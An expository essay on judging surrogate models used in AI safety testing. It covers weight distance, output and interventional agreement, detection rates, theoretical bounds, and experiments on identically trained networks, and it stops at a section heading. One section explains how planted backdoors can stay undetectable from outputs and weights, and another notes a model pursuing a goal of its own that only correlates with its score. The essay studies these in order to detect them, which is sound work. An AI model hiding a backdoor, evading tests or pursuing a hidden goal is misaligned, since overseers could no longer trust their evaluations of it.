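# Judging Surrogate Models: Closeness of Weights or Agreement in Behavior

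## Surrogate models and four ways to judge them

A surrogate model is a model that people study or test in place of another, the original, whose behavior they want to know. The surrogate is simpler, takes less compute to run, or is easier to read. Findings about it apply to the original only to the extent that the two behave alike. The practice is older than today's language models. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists papers from 1995 onward that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original's.

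A surrogate can be easier to test than the system it stands in for. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, searched for failures in robots and driving software. A trial on a real robot uses up resources and can damage the machine, whereas a simulated run of their four-legged robot took about two seconds, so they could do 2,000 of them. A surrogate can also be easier to understand. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, describe how researchers replace a network's internal representations with simpler ones that a person can follow, hoping to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations.

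Researchers sometimes use a surrogate because they cannot access the original model. The companies behind most widely used language models let outsiders send and receive text and, at best, see the probabilities of a few likely next words. Methods that inspect a network's internals need far more access. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that academic groups therefore study small open models and hope that the results also hold for the closed ones.

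Several kinds of surrogate recur in the research. A fine-tuned copy is a duplicate of a network that has been trained further on a narrower set of examples. A compressed copy is the same network with some of its numbers removed or stored less precisely. A distilled student is a separate, usually smaller network trained to reproduce the outputs of another network, its teacher. A network with simplified internals keeps most of the original but replaces some parts with ones a person can read. An earlier checkpoint is a version of the original saved before its training ended.

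### Weights, training and distribution shift

A neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Developers of large models first pre-train a base model on billions or trillions of examples, then fine-tune it for particular uses. If two networks have the same architecture (the same layout of layers and connections), any difference in what they compute comes from their weights. Some developers let anyone download the weights, while others keep them private and offer access only through an interface.

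A network's training examples contain a particular mix of languages, topics and styles. Its training distribution is the probability distribution that describes this mix, stating how likely each input is. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs at test time no longer follow the training distribution. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes this condition as p_train ≠ p_test.

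Such shifts occur unintentionally in ordinary use. Users' prompts change over time and differ between places and groups, so they drift away from the prompts used in fine-tuning. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines 192 settings of this kind with 81 trained models. A shift can also be narrow and deliberate, such as a single phrase inserted into a prompt. Either kind of shift can bring out a hidden behavior, which is something a model does or can do that ordinary inputs do not reveal.

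### The four standards

Let f be the original model and g the surrogate, with weights θ and θ′. Let P be the distribution of inputs used to build or check the surrogate, and let Q be a shifted distribution, such as the inputs the original will receive in use.

Weight distance is a measure of how far apart the two sets of weights are. Its relative form is

‖θ − θ′‖ / ‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Zero means that no weight has changed. One means that the change is as large as the original weights themselves. Fine-tuning often gives a value close to zero. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which deals with merging several fine-tuned versions of a model, the released weights have a norm of 1427.2 and one round of fine-tuning moved them by 6.34, a relative distance of about 0.4%. *ZipLLM* (2025) likewise shows only small differences, centered on zero,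 between the language model Llama 3.1 8B and three fine-tuned versions of it.

However, a figure such as 0.4% can correspond to a small or large change in behavior, because the norm adds up many weight changes without separating those that affect a given output from those that do not. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) computes the ratio for each layer, which at least shows where the changes are.

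Computing weight distance requires the weights of both networks but no inputs. The architectures must also match, so weight distance is undefined between a distilled student and a teacher with more layers. If researchers have replaced parts of a network, they can compute the ratio over only the weights that both versions share, as *LENS* (2026) does for networks with simplified normalization steps.

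On-distribution agreement leaves the weights aside and compares outputs. Its simplest form is the probability that the two models give the same answer:

Pr[f(x) = g(x)], with x drawn from P

In practice, testers run both models on a finite sample and count the matches. Most networks produce more than a single answer, though. They assign a probability to every possible answer, and these probabilities can differ a good deal even when the top answer is the same. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) captures that difference. If the original's output probabilities are p and the surrogate's are q, then

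KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original gives 90% to refusing a request and 10% to complying, while the surrogate gives 60% and 40%. Both have the same top answer, so the input counts as a match, yet the KL divergence is 0.23 (using natural logarithms). With the two models exchanged it is 0.31, because the measure is not symmetric. Averaged over inputs, the standard becomes

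E[KL(pₓ‖qₓ)], with x drawn from P

where pₓ and qₓ are the two models' output probabilities on input x. Both versions need only outputs, but KL divergence needs them as probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because those models' interfaces do not provide any.

Two models can agree often without one copying the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained models that answer 55%, 75% and 95% of test questions correctly. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of the questions, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. To correct for this, Stanton and colleagues train a second student by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher. If that student matches the first teacher as often as the first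 teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from both models being right.

Off-distribution agreement uses the same two formulas with x drawn from Q instead of P. The definitions don't require scores on Q to be close to scores on P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that perfect behavior on the training inputs need not constrain what a network does on the inputs it receives in deployment. Similarly, two networks that match on P may differ elsewhere, unless some further condition of the kind that mathematical bounds require rules this out. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) accordingly defines a surrogate's fidelity only relative to a stated distribution, which need not be the one used to fit the surrogate.

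Judging a surrogate this way again requires access to outputs. It also requires knowledge of the shift, since someone has to collect or construct inputs from Q, which is often the hard part. If the danger depends on a phrase that nobody suspects, a sample of ordinary prompts will rarely or never contain it. A tester who has plenty of the right inputs and can run the original on all of them has little need for a surrogate.

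For interventional agreement, the tester deliberately changes one thing and checks whether the two models respond alike. The change can be to a factor that generates the input. In a restaurant review, the quality of the food and the quality of the service are such factors. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, worked with a collection of 2,299 reviews that human annotators had edited, for instance to turn a negative opinion of the food into a positive one while keeping everything else the same. The originals and the edits came to 15,089 texts. If x′ is the edited version of x, the standard is

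Pr[f(x′) = g(x′)]

and a stricter version compares the size of the change, f(x′) − f(x), with g(x′) − g(x). This form needs outputs and a causal description of the data, meaning an account of which factors produce the input and how to alter one without disturbing the others. Such edits are always approximations. Nobody can observe the review that the same diner would have written after the same meal with better service.

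Chlenski and colleagues used a cruder intervention that needs no causal description. They deleted one sentence at a time from the prompts of a yes-or-no reading test and measured how far each deletion moved a model's answer. Across pairs drawn from eleven models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers themselves and 0.45 for the responses to deletion. Models that agreed on the answer often differed on which sentences mattered. Much of the gap arises, though, because most models get most answers right. For questions whose correct answer was "true", the two figures were 0.50 and 0.43, and for "false" they were 0.41 and 0.43.

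The change can also be to an internal part. In an interchange intervention, the tester runs a network on an input x but overwrites one part of its internal state, H, with the values that H takes on for a second input s. The tester then makes the matching replacement in the corresponding part of the surrogate, V, and compares the outputs:

Pr[f(x with H set to H(s)) = g(x with V set to V(s))]

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matched replacements that give the same output in both models. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. Calculating it requires access to the internals of both models and a map of which part corresponds to which.

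*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example in which a readable causal model with two intermediate variables stands in for a network that takes two true-or-false inputs. The network gives the correct output on all four possible inputs. Each variable allows 16 interchange interventions, one for every ordered pair of inputs. The network and the causal model produce different outputs in six of the 32 interventions, for an accuracy of 81.25%. This internal mismatch cannot affect what the network does in use, because its output is correct on every possible input. A similar mismatch might affect the behavior of a large network, which has too many possible inputs to list.

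### Fidelity and accuracy

All four standards measure fidelity, which is closeness to the original model, rather than accuracy, which is closeness to the right answer. Eshbaugh (2025) illustrates the difference in *Faithful to What?* with a network that predicts medical insurance costs. A linear formula trained to imitate the network explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network itself explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78%.

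A surrogate can also become more accurate than the network it imitates without becoming more faithful to it. Eshbaugh trained a second network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and tested it on the top tenth. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about the same in both groups, roughly 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Its errors were larger than the network's in the middle group but smaller in the top tenth.

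A surrogate can even gain accuracy by being less faithful. Stanton and colleagues observe that a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it, and close matching is difficult. The extra accuracy is welcome to someone who wants a good small model, but it is a defect in a safety test, because a surrogate that avoids the original's mistakes cannot reveal them.

### When a surrogate reveals danger

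Suppose that the original misbehaves on some of the inputs from Q. The detection rate is the share of those inputs on which the surrogate misbehaves too:

Pr[g misbehaves on x, given that f does], with x drawn from Q

The false-alarm rate covers the remaining inputs, on which the original behaves well, and is the share of them on which the surrogate misbehaves:

Pr[g misbehaves on x, given that f does not], with x drawn from Q

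Parashar and colleagues explain that a driving scenario may look critical in a simulator because of simplified physics but be harmless on the real system, while one that looks safe in the simulator may still cause a severe failure in reality.

A high agreement score does not guarantee a high detection rate, even on the shifted inputs. If the original behaves dangerously on 100 of 10,000 inputs from Q and the surrogate never does, the two models agree on whether to behave dangerously in 99% of cases. The surrogate's false-alarm rate is zero, but so is its detection rate. A surrogate that behaves dangerously on every input has a perfect detection rate and is equally useless, so the detection and false-alarm rates have to be reported together.

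A related measure, the transfer rate, starts with inputs that already make some model fail. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) counts how many of 117 altered instructions, developed on some computer-operating AI agents, also make another agent act unsafely. If the instructions are developed on the surrogate and tested on the original, the transfer rate indicates how many of the surrogate's failures also occur in the original. It does not measure failures that only the original has.

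A surrogate that behaves well on a dangerous input may lack the harmful behavior, or the test may have failed to elicit it. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to a harmful action on one run and a harmless one on the next. For this reason, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* counts an instruction as transferred if it produces unsafe behavior in at least one of three runs. Even so, an agent that acts unsafely 10% of the time would act safely in all three runs about 73% of the time. The wording may matter too, since a compressed copy could retain a behavior but respond to a slightly different phrase.

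A low detection rate may mean that the surrogate has the behavior but rarely shows it, or that it lacks the behavior. If the behavior is present, more runs, reworded inputs or some additional training may bring it out. If it is absent, the tester needs a different surrogate or access to the original.

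## What mathematics guarantees about close weights and matching outputs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, as long as its assumptions hold, while a test only shows how two models behave on the inputs tried. Most of the results below are inequalities showing that if some measurable quantity is small, the difference in behavior stays under a limit. How useful they are to a tester depends on how high that limit is and whether the assumptions fit the models being compared.

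### A bound from weight distance

Suppose the original network f has L layers. Layer i multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wᵢ. Between layers, the network applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The spectral norm ‖Wᵢ‖ is the largest factor by which Wᵢ can lengthen a vector. The surrogate g has the same layers, but with weights Wᵢ + ΔWᵢ.

One way to compare them is to turn f into g by swapping one layer at a time. Consider the step that swaps layer i:

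- The vector arriving at layer i is the same before and after the swap. Its length is at most ‖x‖ times the norms of the earlier layers, because ReLU never lengthens a vector.
- The swap changes the layer's output by at most ‖ΔWᵢ‖ times that length.
- The later layers can magnify this difference by at most the product of their norms, because ReLU never moves two vectors further apart.

Adding up all L steps gives

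‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · Σᵢ ( ‖ΔWᵢ‖ · Πⱼ≠ᵢ ‖Wⱼ‖ )

where each ‖Wⱼ‖ stands for the larger of the layer's norms before and after the change. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a version that needs only the original's norms. In exchange, it has an extra factor of e (about 2.72) and assumes that no layer changes by more than 1/L of its norm.

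This bound has the advantage of not depending on P or Q. It holds for every input of a given length, including one with a trigger phrase nobody suspects. If the right-hand side were smaller than half the gap between the original's scores for refusing and complying, the surrogate would certainly make the same choice as the original.

In a deep network, however, the right-hand side is usually enormous. Suppose a network has 30 layers, each with norm 2 before and after the change, and each layer changes by 0.01, or 0.5% of its norm. Every term in the sum is then 0.01 × 2²⁹, or about 5.4 million, and the 30 terms come to about 160 million. The outputs could therefore differ by up to 160 million times the length of the input, a bound too loose to be useful. To guarantee a difference no longer than the input itself, each layer could change by at most 6 × 10⁻¹¹, far less than the rounding error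 of 32-bit numbers. With layers of norm 1, the same changes of 0.01 would give a factor of 0.3. Neyshabur and colleagues note that the exponential growth with depth disappears when the norms are close to one.

In some networks, a small change in the weights does grow into a large change in the output. A chain of 30 layers, each with a single node and a weight of 2, multiplies a positive input by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Lowering every weight to 1.99 reduces the output by about 150 million times the input, which is close to the limit. A wide network reaches its limit only if every layer stretches the signal as much as it can and every weight change is in the worst possible direction. Like weight distance, the bound ignores the direction of a change, although according to *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026), networks are much more sensitive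 to some directions than to others. Finding out how far the outputs actually move requires measuring them.

The derivation also applies only to simple layered networks. Language models contain attention layers, in which the input determines how strongly the words affect one another, so the norms of the weights alone do not limit how much such a layer can magnify a difference.

### Distant weights with identical outputs

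The converse would be that models with the same outputs have similar weights. It fails even for tiny networks. Consider one with two hidden nodes:

f(x) = 1 · max(0, 3x) + 2 · max(0, −x)

The network's two hidden nodes have incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 2. Swapping the nodes, along with their connections, gives incoming weights −1 and 3 and outgoing weights 2 and 1. The function is exactly the same because only the order of the sum has changed, but the relative weight distance is 1.5. A layer with n nodes has n! such orderings.

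Networks with ReLU have another symmetry. For a node with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, and any positive number c,

(b/c) · max(0, cax) = b · max(0, ax)

so replacing (a, b) with (ca, b/c) leaves the output unchanged. If a and b are both 1 and c is 1,000, the new weights are 1,000 and 0.001, and the relative distance is about 706. A larger c makes it as large as one likes. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, credit the observation to a 2017 paper by Dinh and others, who used it to show that some popular measures of a trained network are arbitrary.

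Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, propose a distance that rescaling does not affect. They follow each path through the network from input to output and multiply the weights along it. Rescaling a node turns the product ab into ca · b/c, which is the same number. If Φ(θ) is the list of all these products, then

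‖f(x) − g(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and ‖·‖∞ takes the largest one. The theorem requires that no weight change sign between the two networks. Removing weights or rounding them meets this condition, so the bound suits compressed copies. It covers many networks used for images but not attention layers.

The path distance removes the false alarms caused by rescaling, but it can still be large. For the chain of 30 nodes, it is about 150 million, which equals the actual change in output for an input of 1. In wider networks, it adds up the differences on all paths, even those that cancel in the output.

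Many weight settings can produce the same function, so a fairer question is whether two similar functions have at least one pair of settings that are close together. This property is called inverse stability, and *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that it fails. The paper constructs a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink to zero everywhere on a bounded region, while any weights that produce the same functions must grow without limit. Setting every weight to zero produces the function that is zero everywhere, so the outputs become almost the same as that function's while the distance between the weights grows without limit. The theorem applies to networks with at least two layers, at least three nodes in the first hidden layer and one output. It covers every activation function (the function applied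 between layers, such as ReLU) that is not a straight line and has limited steepness.

Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give a small example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

gₖ(x) = k · max(0, kx₁) − k · max(0, kx₁ − x₂/k²)

The two terms nearly cancel, so the output is never larger than 1/k. But in a thin wedge where only one term is active, the function has a slope of k². For k = 10, the output is at most 0.1 but the slope reaches 100. Only large weights can produce a steep slope, so no choice of small weights computes this function.

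This suggests comparing not only outputs but also Jacobians, the tables of rates at which each output changes with each input. Berner and colleagues show that even matching Jacobians do not ensure close weights if, for example, one weight of a node is large while the other is zero, or if two nodes respond to the same direction. For two-layer ReLU networks that meet conditions excluding such cases, they prove that if the Jacobians differ by at most s, the second network's function can be produced by weights within 4√s of the first network's. If the Jacobians differ by at most 0.0001, for example, each weight needs to differ by at most 0.04. They leave the question open for deeper networks.

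A large weight distance is therefore no evidence that a surrogate is unfaithful. These symmetries matter most when two networks are trained separately. A fine-tuned or compressed copy starts from the original's weights, so its nodes normally keep their order and scale.

### From familiar inputs to shifted ones

Agreement in outputs leads to a different kind of bound, one that depends on how far the inputs shift. Let D be the set of inputs on which the original and the surrogate disagree, and let ε be its probability under P. Suppose that Q gives no input more than M times the probability that P gives it. Then

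Q(D) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ M · P(x) = Mε

where both sums run over the inputs in D. So disagreement grows by at most the factor M. The same argument works for the average KL divergence, which is at most M times as large under Q as under P. It requires nothing about the architecture or the weights, and it applies to distilled students as well as to copies.

The bound that uses M gives no guarantee if Q contains even one input that never occurs under P, because no finite M then exists. A bound based on the total variation distance, TV, covers this case. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs, so disagreement under Q is at most ε + TV. If 10% of the shifted inputs are new and the rest are as before, disagreement can rise by at most 10 percentage points. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues,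 2021) proves a bound of this type for classifiers with two possible answers.

The shift from P to Q determines which of the two bounds is lower. In an example adapted from the same paper, the inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, with the negative inputs spread evenly over their range and the positive inputs over theirs. Under P, 10% of the inputs are negative; under Q, 90% are. M is therefore 9 and TV is 0.8. If the original changes its answer at 0 and the surrogate at −0.01, they disagree on 0.1% of inputs from P. The bound with M limits disagreement under Q to 0.9%, which is the actual rate, while the bound with TV allows 80.1%.

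A rare harmful behavior shows what these bounds mean for a safety test. Suppose the original gives a harmful response to one in 1,000,000 ordinary inputs, those with a certain trigger, while the surrogate never does, and the two agree on all other inputs. Their agreement is 99.9999%, but the detection rate is zero. A tester who compares them on 100,000 random inputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing any difference. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about 3 million inputs, because the chance of seeing none in n inputs is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 at about that number.

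Now suppose the trigger starts to appear in 10% of inputs. M is 0.1 divided by 0.000001, or 100,000, so the bound allows disagreement on up to 10% of inputs. The models disagree on exactly 10%, so no better bound is possible from ε and M alone.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee for the detection rate. Let r be the share of inputs from Q on which the original misbehaves. The surrogate can miss only those on which the two models disagree, and these make up at most Mε of all inputs. Hence

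detection rate ≥ 1 − Mε/r

In the example, r and Mε are both 0.1, so the guaranteed detection rate is zero. To guarantee 90% detection, ε would have to be at most one in 10 million. Establishing this with 95% confidence by random sampling takes about 30 million comparisons with no disagreements. The tester also has to know M and r, which means knowing roughly what the shift will be and how often the original will misbehave.

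### Agents that act over many steps

If a model acts as an agent, its actions affect the inputs it receives next. A surrogate that makes a mistake may then face situations the original would never have reached. The shift from P to Q happens within a single run, even though nothing outside the agent has changed.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed a learner that imitates an expert for T steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner's error rate, averaged over the steps, is ε in the situations that the expert visits. If errors did not affect later steps, they would add at most Tε to the total loss. Because they can, Ross and Bagnell prove, the added loss can be as high as T²ε.

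With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 10 instead of 0.1. Along the expert's path, the learner makes an average of 0.1 errors per run. In the worst case, these errors all fall on the first step, so the learner goes wrong immediately in 10% of runs. If it never recovers, it incurs the full cost of 1 at all 100 steps of those runs, which averages 10 across all runs. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the average extra cost is still about 4.9.

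The bound holds however the learner behaves after an error, so an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes will do much better than the bound. For a safety test, though, the surrogate has to reach the dangerous situation. If the original does something harmful at the end of a 100-step task, and the surrogate independently matches each step with 99% probability, it follows the original through all 100 steps in only about 37% of runs.

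Testers can avoid the problem by giving both models the same recorded histories and comparing only the next action. That measures agreement in situations the original visits, but it does not show what the surrogate would do in its own runs. A tester who relies on complete runs of the surrogate therefore needs the stronger evidence.

### Behavior that no efficient search of outputs can find

In the one-in-a-million example, more samples eventually find the trigger, and a clever search might find it sooner. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can find from outputs. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has deliberately built into a model and can activate with a secret. A procedure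 is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Even if it can choose its inputs freely, such a procedure has only a negligible chance of finding any input on which the altered model differs from the clean one. The holder of the secret can slightly change almost any input to obtain the answer they want.

An efficient procedure that builds a student purely from the altered model's answers will therefore almost certainly receive the same answers the clean model would have given. The student then turns out as it would have without the backdoor, so its detection rate on the secret inputs is no better than that of a student of the clean model. High agreement on any inputs the tester can efficiently generate does not improve that rate.

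The theorem shows that such models can exist, not that harmful behaviors arising by accident in ordinary training are equally well hidden. A backdoor that responds to a short phrase may also be far easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for certain simple training methods, inspecting the weights does not reveal the backdoor, so access to a model's internals does not always solve the problem either.

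### Shifts as changes to causes

The bounds with M and TV allow any change from P to Q, which is one reason why they are so weak. Real shifts often have more structure. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, represent a shift as an intervention on the process that generates the data. The probability of a complete set of values v₁, …, vₙ is a product with one factor for each variable:

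P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | the direct causes of vᵢ)

An intervention replaces one or more of these factors and leaves the others alone. For instance, when a restaurant hires a worse cook, the food gets worse, but diners write about good and bad food as they did before. Some shifts do not fit this description well. Richens and Everitt mention selection bias, which would arise here if only angry diners posted their reviews.

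Even if we know that a shift is an intervention, we can't always predict its effect from ordinary data. If two variables always occur together, the data look the same whichever one causes the other, but forcing one to change affects the other only if the first causes the second. The causal hierarchy theorem (Bareinboim et al., 2022) shows more generally that observational data alone are almost never enough to answer all questions about interventions.

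The same gap exists between models. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and tries to maximize the share of patients who do well. It has an internal causal model of how treatment, blood pressure and health are related. Two different internal models, here called A and B, fit everything that anyone could observe among ordinary patients, including the results of both treatments. Then a second drug corrects everyone's blood pressure, and the two models make opposite predictions:

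| Share of patients expected to do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, models A and B | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good, but disagree about what would happen to the other 60% if a drug corrected theirs, which nobody has observed. If the original uses model A and the surrogate uses model B, both prescribe treatment 1 to ordinary patients. After the shift, the surrogate switches to treatment 0 while the original keeps prescribing treatment 1.

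Bellot and colleagues also derive when observation is sufficient. They assume that the AI picks whatever is best according to its internal model, and that this model correctly reproduces the effects of each decision in the training environment. If the shift then fixes blood pressure at a good level, an observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

P₁(good pressure, patient does well) + P₀(good pressure, patient does badly) > 1

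where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities among ordinary patients who receive treatments 1 and 0. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so neither treatment can be excluded in this way, and the corresponding sum for treatment 1 is only 0.2. If more than two-thirds of ordinary patients had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the sum would exceed 1. As with M, prediction becomes possible when the shifted condition was already common.

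Evidence from several environments narrows the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that some part of its environment has changed and the observer does not know how it changed, the observer cannot rule out any decision by the AI, however much data there is from before the change.

### What adapting to many shifts implies

Richens and Everitt start instead with an agent that does well under many shifts and ask what it must have learned. The agent makes one decision from partial observations of its environment, and a utility function scores the result. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average.

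The theorems share several assumptions. The set of environment variables must include all common causes. The agent's decision must not influence the other variables that determine its score, so the theorems cover classifying an image but not steering a robot. Some change in the environment must alter which decision is best. The shifts in the environment are local interventions or random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent knows which shift has occurred, and it cannot retrain.

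Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent chooses optimally under all these shifts. For almost all decision tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions are then enough to reconstruct the complete causal model of everything that affects the score. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the score varies but never its average.

The proof finds the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose treatment 1 is better by an amount *a* under one intervention, and treatment 0 is better by an amount *b* under another. If the first intervention occurs with probability *p* and the second otherwise, the best choice switches where *pa* = (1 − *p*)*b*. The value of *p* at the switch therefore gives the ratio of *a* to *b*. Enough of these switching points determine all the probabilities in the causal model.

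Theorem 2 allows regret of up to δ under every shift instead of requiring perfect decisions. The reconstructed causal model is then approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may be missing weak causal links. Theorem 3 is the converse. A correct causal model is enough to find the best decisions under any shift of this kind and for any utility function over the same variables. If the model contains small errors, the regret is at most proportional to them.

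Later work extends the idea to agents whose actions change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to extract a model of a fully observed environment from the choices of agents that can achieve a large set of simple goals in it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a similar result for agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

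If an original and a surrogate both met the conditions of Theorem 2, an observer could reconstruct roughly the same causal model from either. Under a new shift of the same kind, the original and the surrogate would choose differently only where the options were nearly equal in value. Agreement under interventions is therefore a more promising standard than agreement on ordinary inputs, if the interventions are varied enough. A few thousand edited restaurant reviews fall far short of the full set of interventions that the theorems require. Matching a readable causal model to a network's internals is also difficult because several internal mechanisms can fit the same network.

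The theorems also tend not to cover hidden harmful behavior. If the utility function penalizes the harm, an original that turns harmful in response to a trigger has high regret under the shift that makes the trigger common, so it does not satisfy the assumptions. If the utility function ignores the harm, a harmful agent and a harmless one can both have low regret, and the theorems cannot be used to tell them apart. The original might also pursue a goal of its own that merely correlates with the measured score. Bellot and colleagues show that their limits on its behavior are wider in this case and disappear if nothing is known about how the goal relates to the score.

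## Experiments on networks trained alike

The bounds show how far two models that agree on familiar inputs could differ on others. To measure how far real networks differ, researchers train many with the same architecture and training set, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks score nearly the same on familiar inputs, and the researchers then compare them on unfamiliar ones.

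### Equal scores, different behavior

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same examples from the MNLI dataset. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer differed. On new MNLI examples, the networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks chose the same label for 93.1% of the examples on average.

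McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence that uses only its words. It fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On HANS pairs where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% (guessing would score 50%). On pairs that only swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

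If a safety test treats a wrong answer on a swapped pair as the dangerous behavior, using the network that scored 66% as a surrogate for the one that scored 0% gives a detection rate of only 34%. With the roles reversed, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%.

The siblings did behave alike on passive sentences. All 100 networks scored between 0% and 4%, wrongly accepting that "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". Testing any one of them would therefore reveal at least 95% of another's mistakes on these pairs. The training data and architecture apparently determine some behaviors, while others vary by chance. A sibling is a good surrogate only for the behaviors they determine, and a tester who trains just one network cannot tell which those are.

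*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. It illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. This rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early case numbers equally well, yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 5% in the second. Comparing their outputs on early data would miss this difference, but comparing their parameters would reveal it.

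Large networks trained alike can also differ in behavior. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated versions.

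Networks with similar accuracy can also disagree on many images. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the 50 networks all had an accuracy of about 26%. Pairs of networks gave different answers for 51% of these images on average, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is expected because accuracy is lower on ObjectNet.

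D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in a medical system. Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. Two of them had almost identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on images from the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type. The team also reproduced the instability on HANS and found that it depends on the pre-training seed too.

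### Interpolating between two networks

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for signs of the word-overlap shortcut in the weights of McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks. They used linear interpolation, which mixes the weights of two networks A and B in varying proportions:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

Each value of α gives a new network on the straight line between A and B. Juneja and colleagues measured its loss L, the number that training tries to reduce, on 512 familiar examples, moving along the line in steps of one-tenth. If the loss stays low all the way, A and B lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The barrier height is

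BH(A, B) = max over α of [L(θ_α) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B))]

Barrier height can miss a bump in the middle of a dip. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. The barrier height is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the two end points. But between the second point and the fourth, the loss rises by 0.2 before falling again. The convexity gap is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line, so here it is 0.2.

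Like weight distance, the convexity gap requires both networks' weights and matching architectures. It also requires familiar inputs, but no unfamiliar ones.

### Basins and shortcuts

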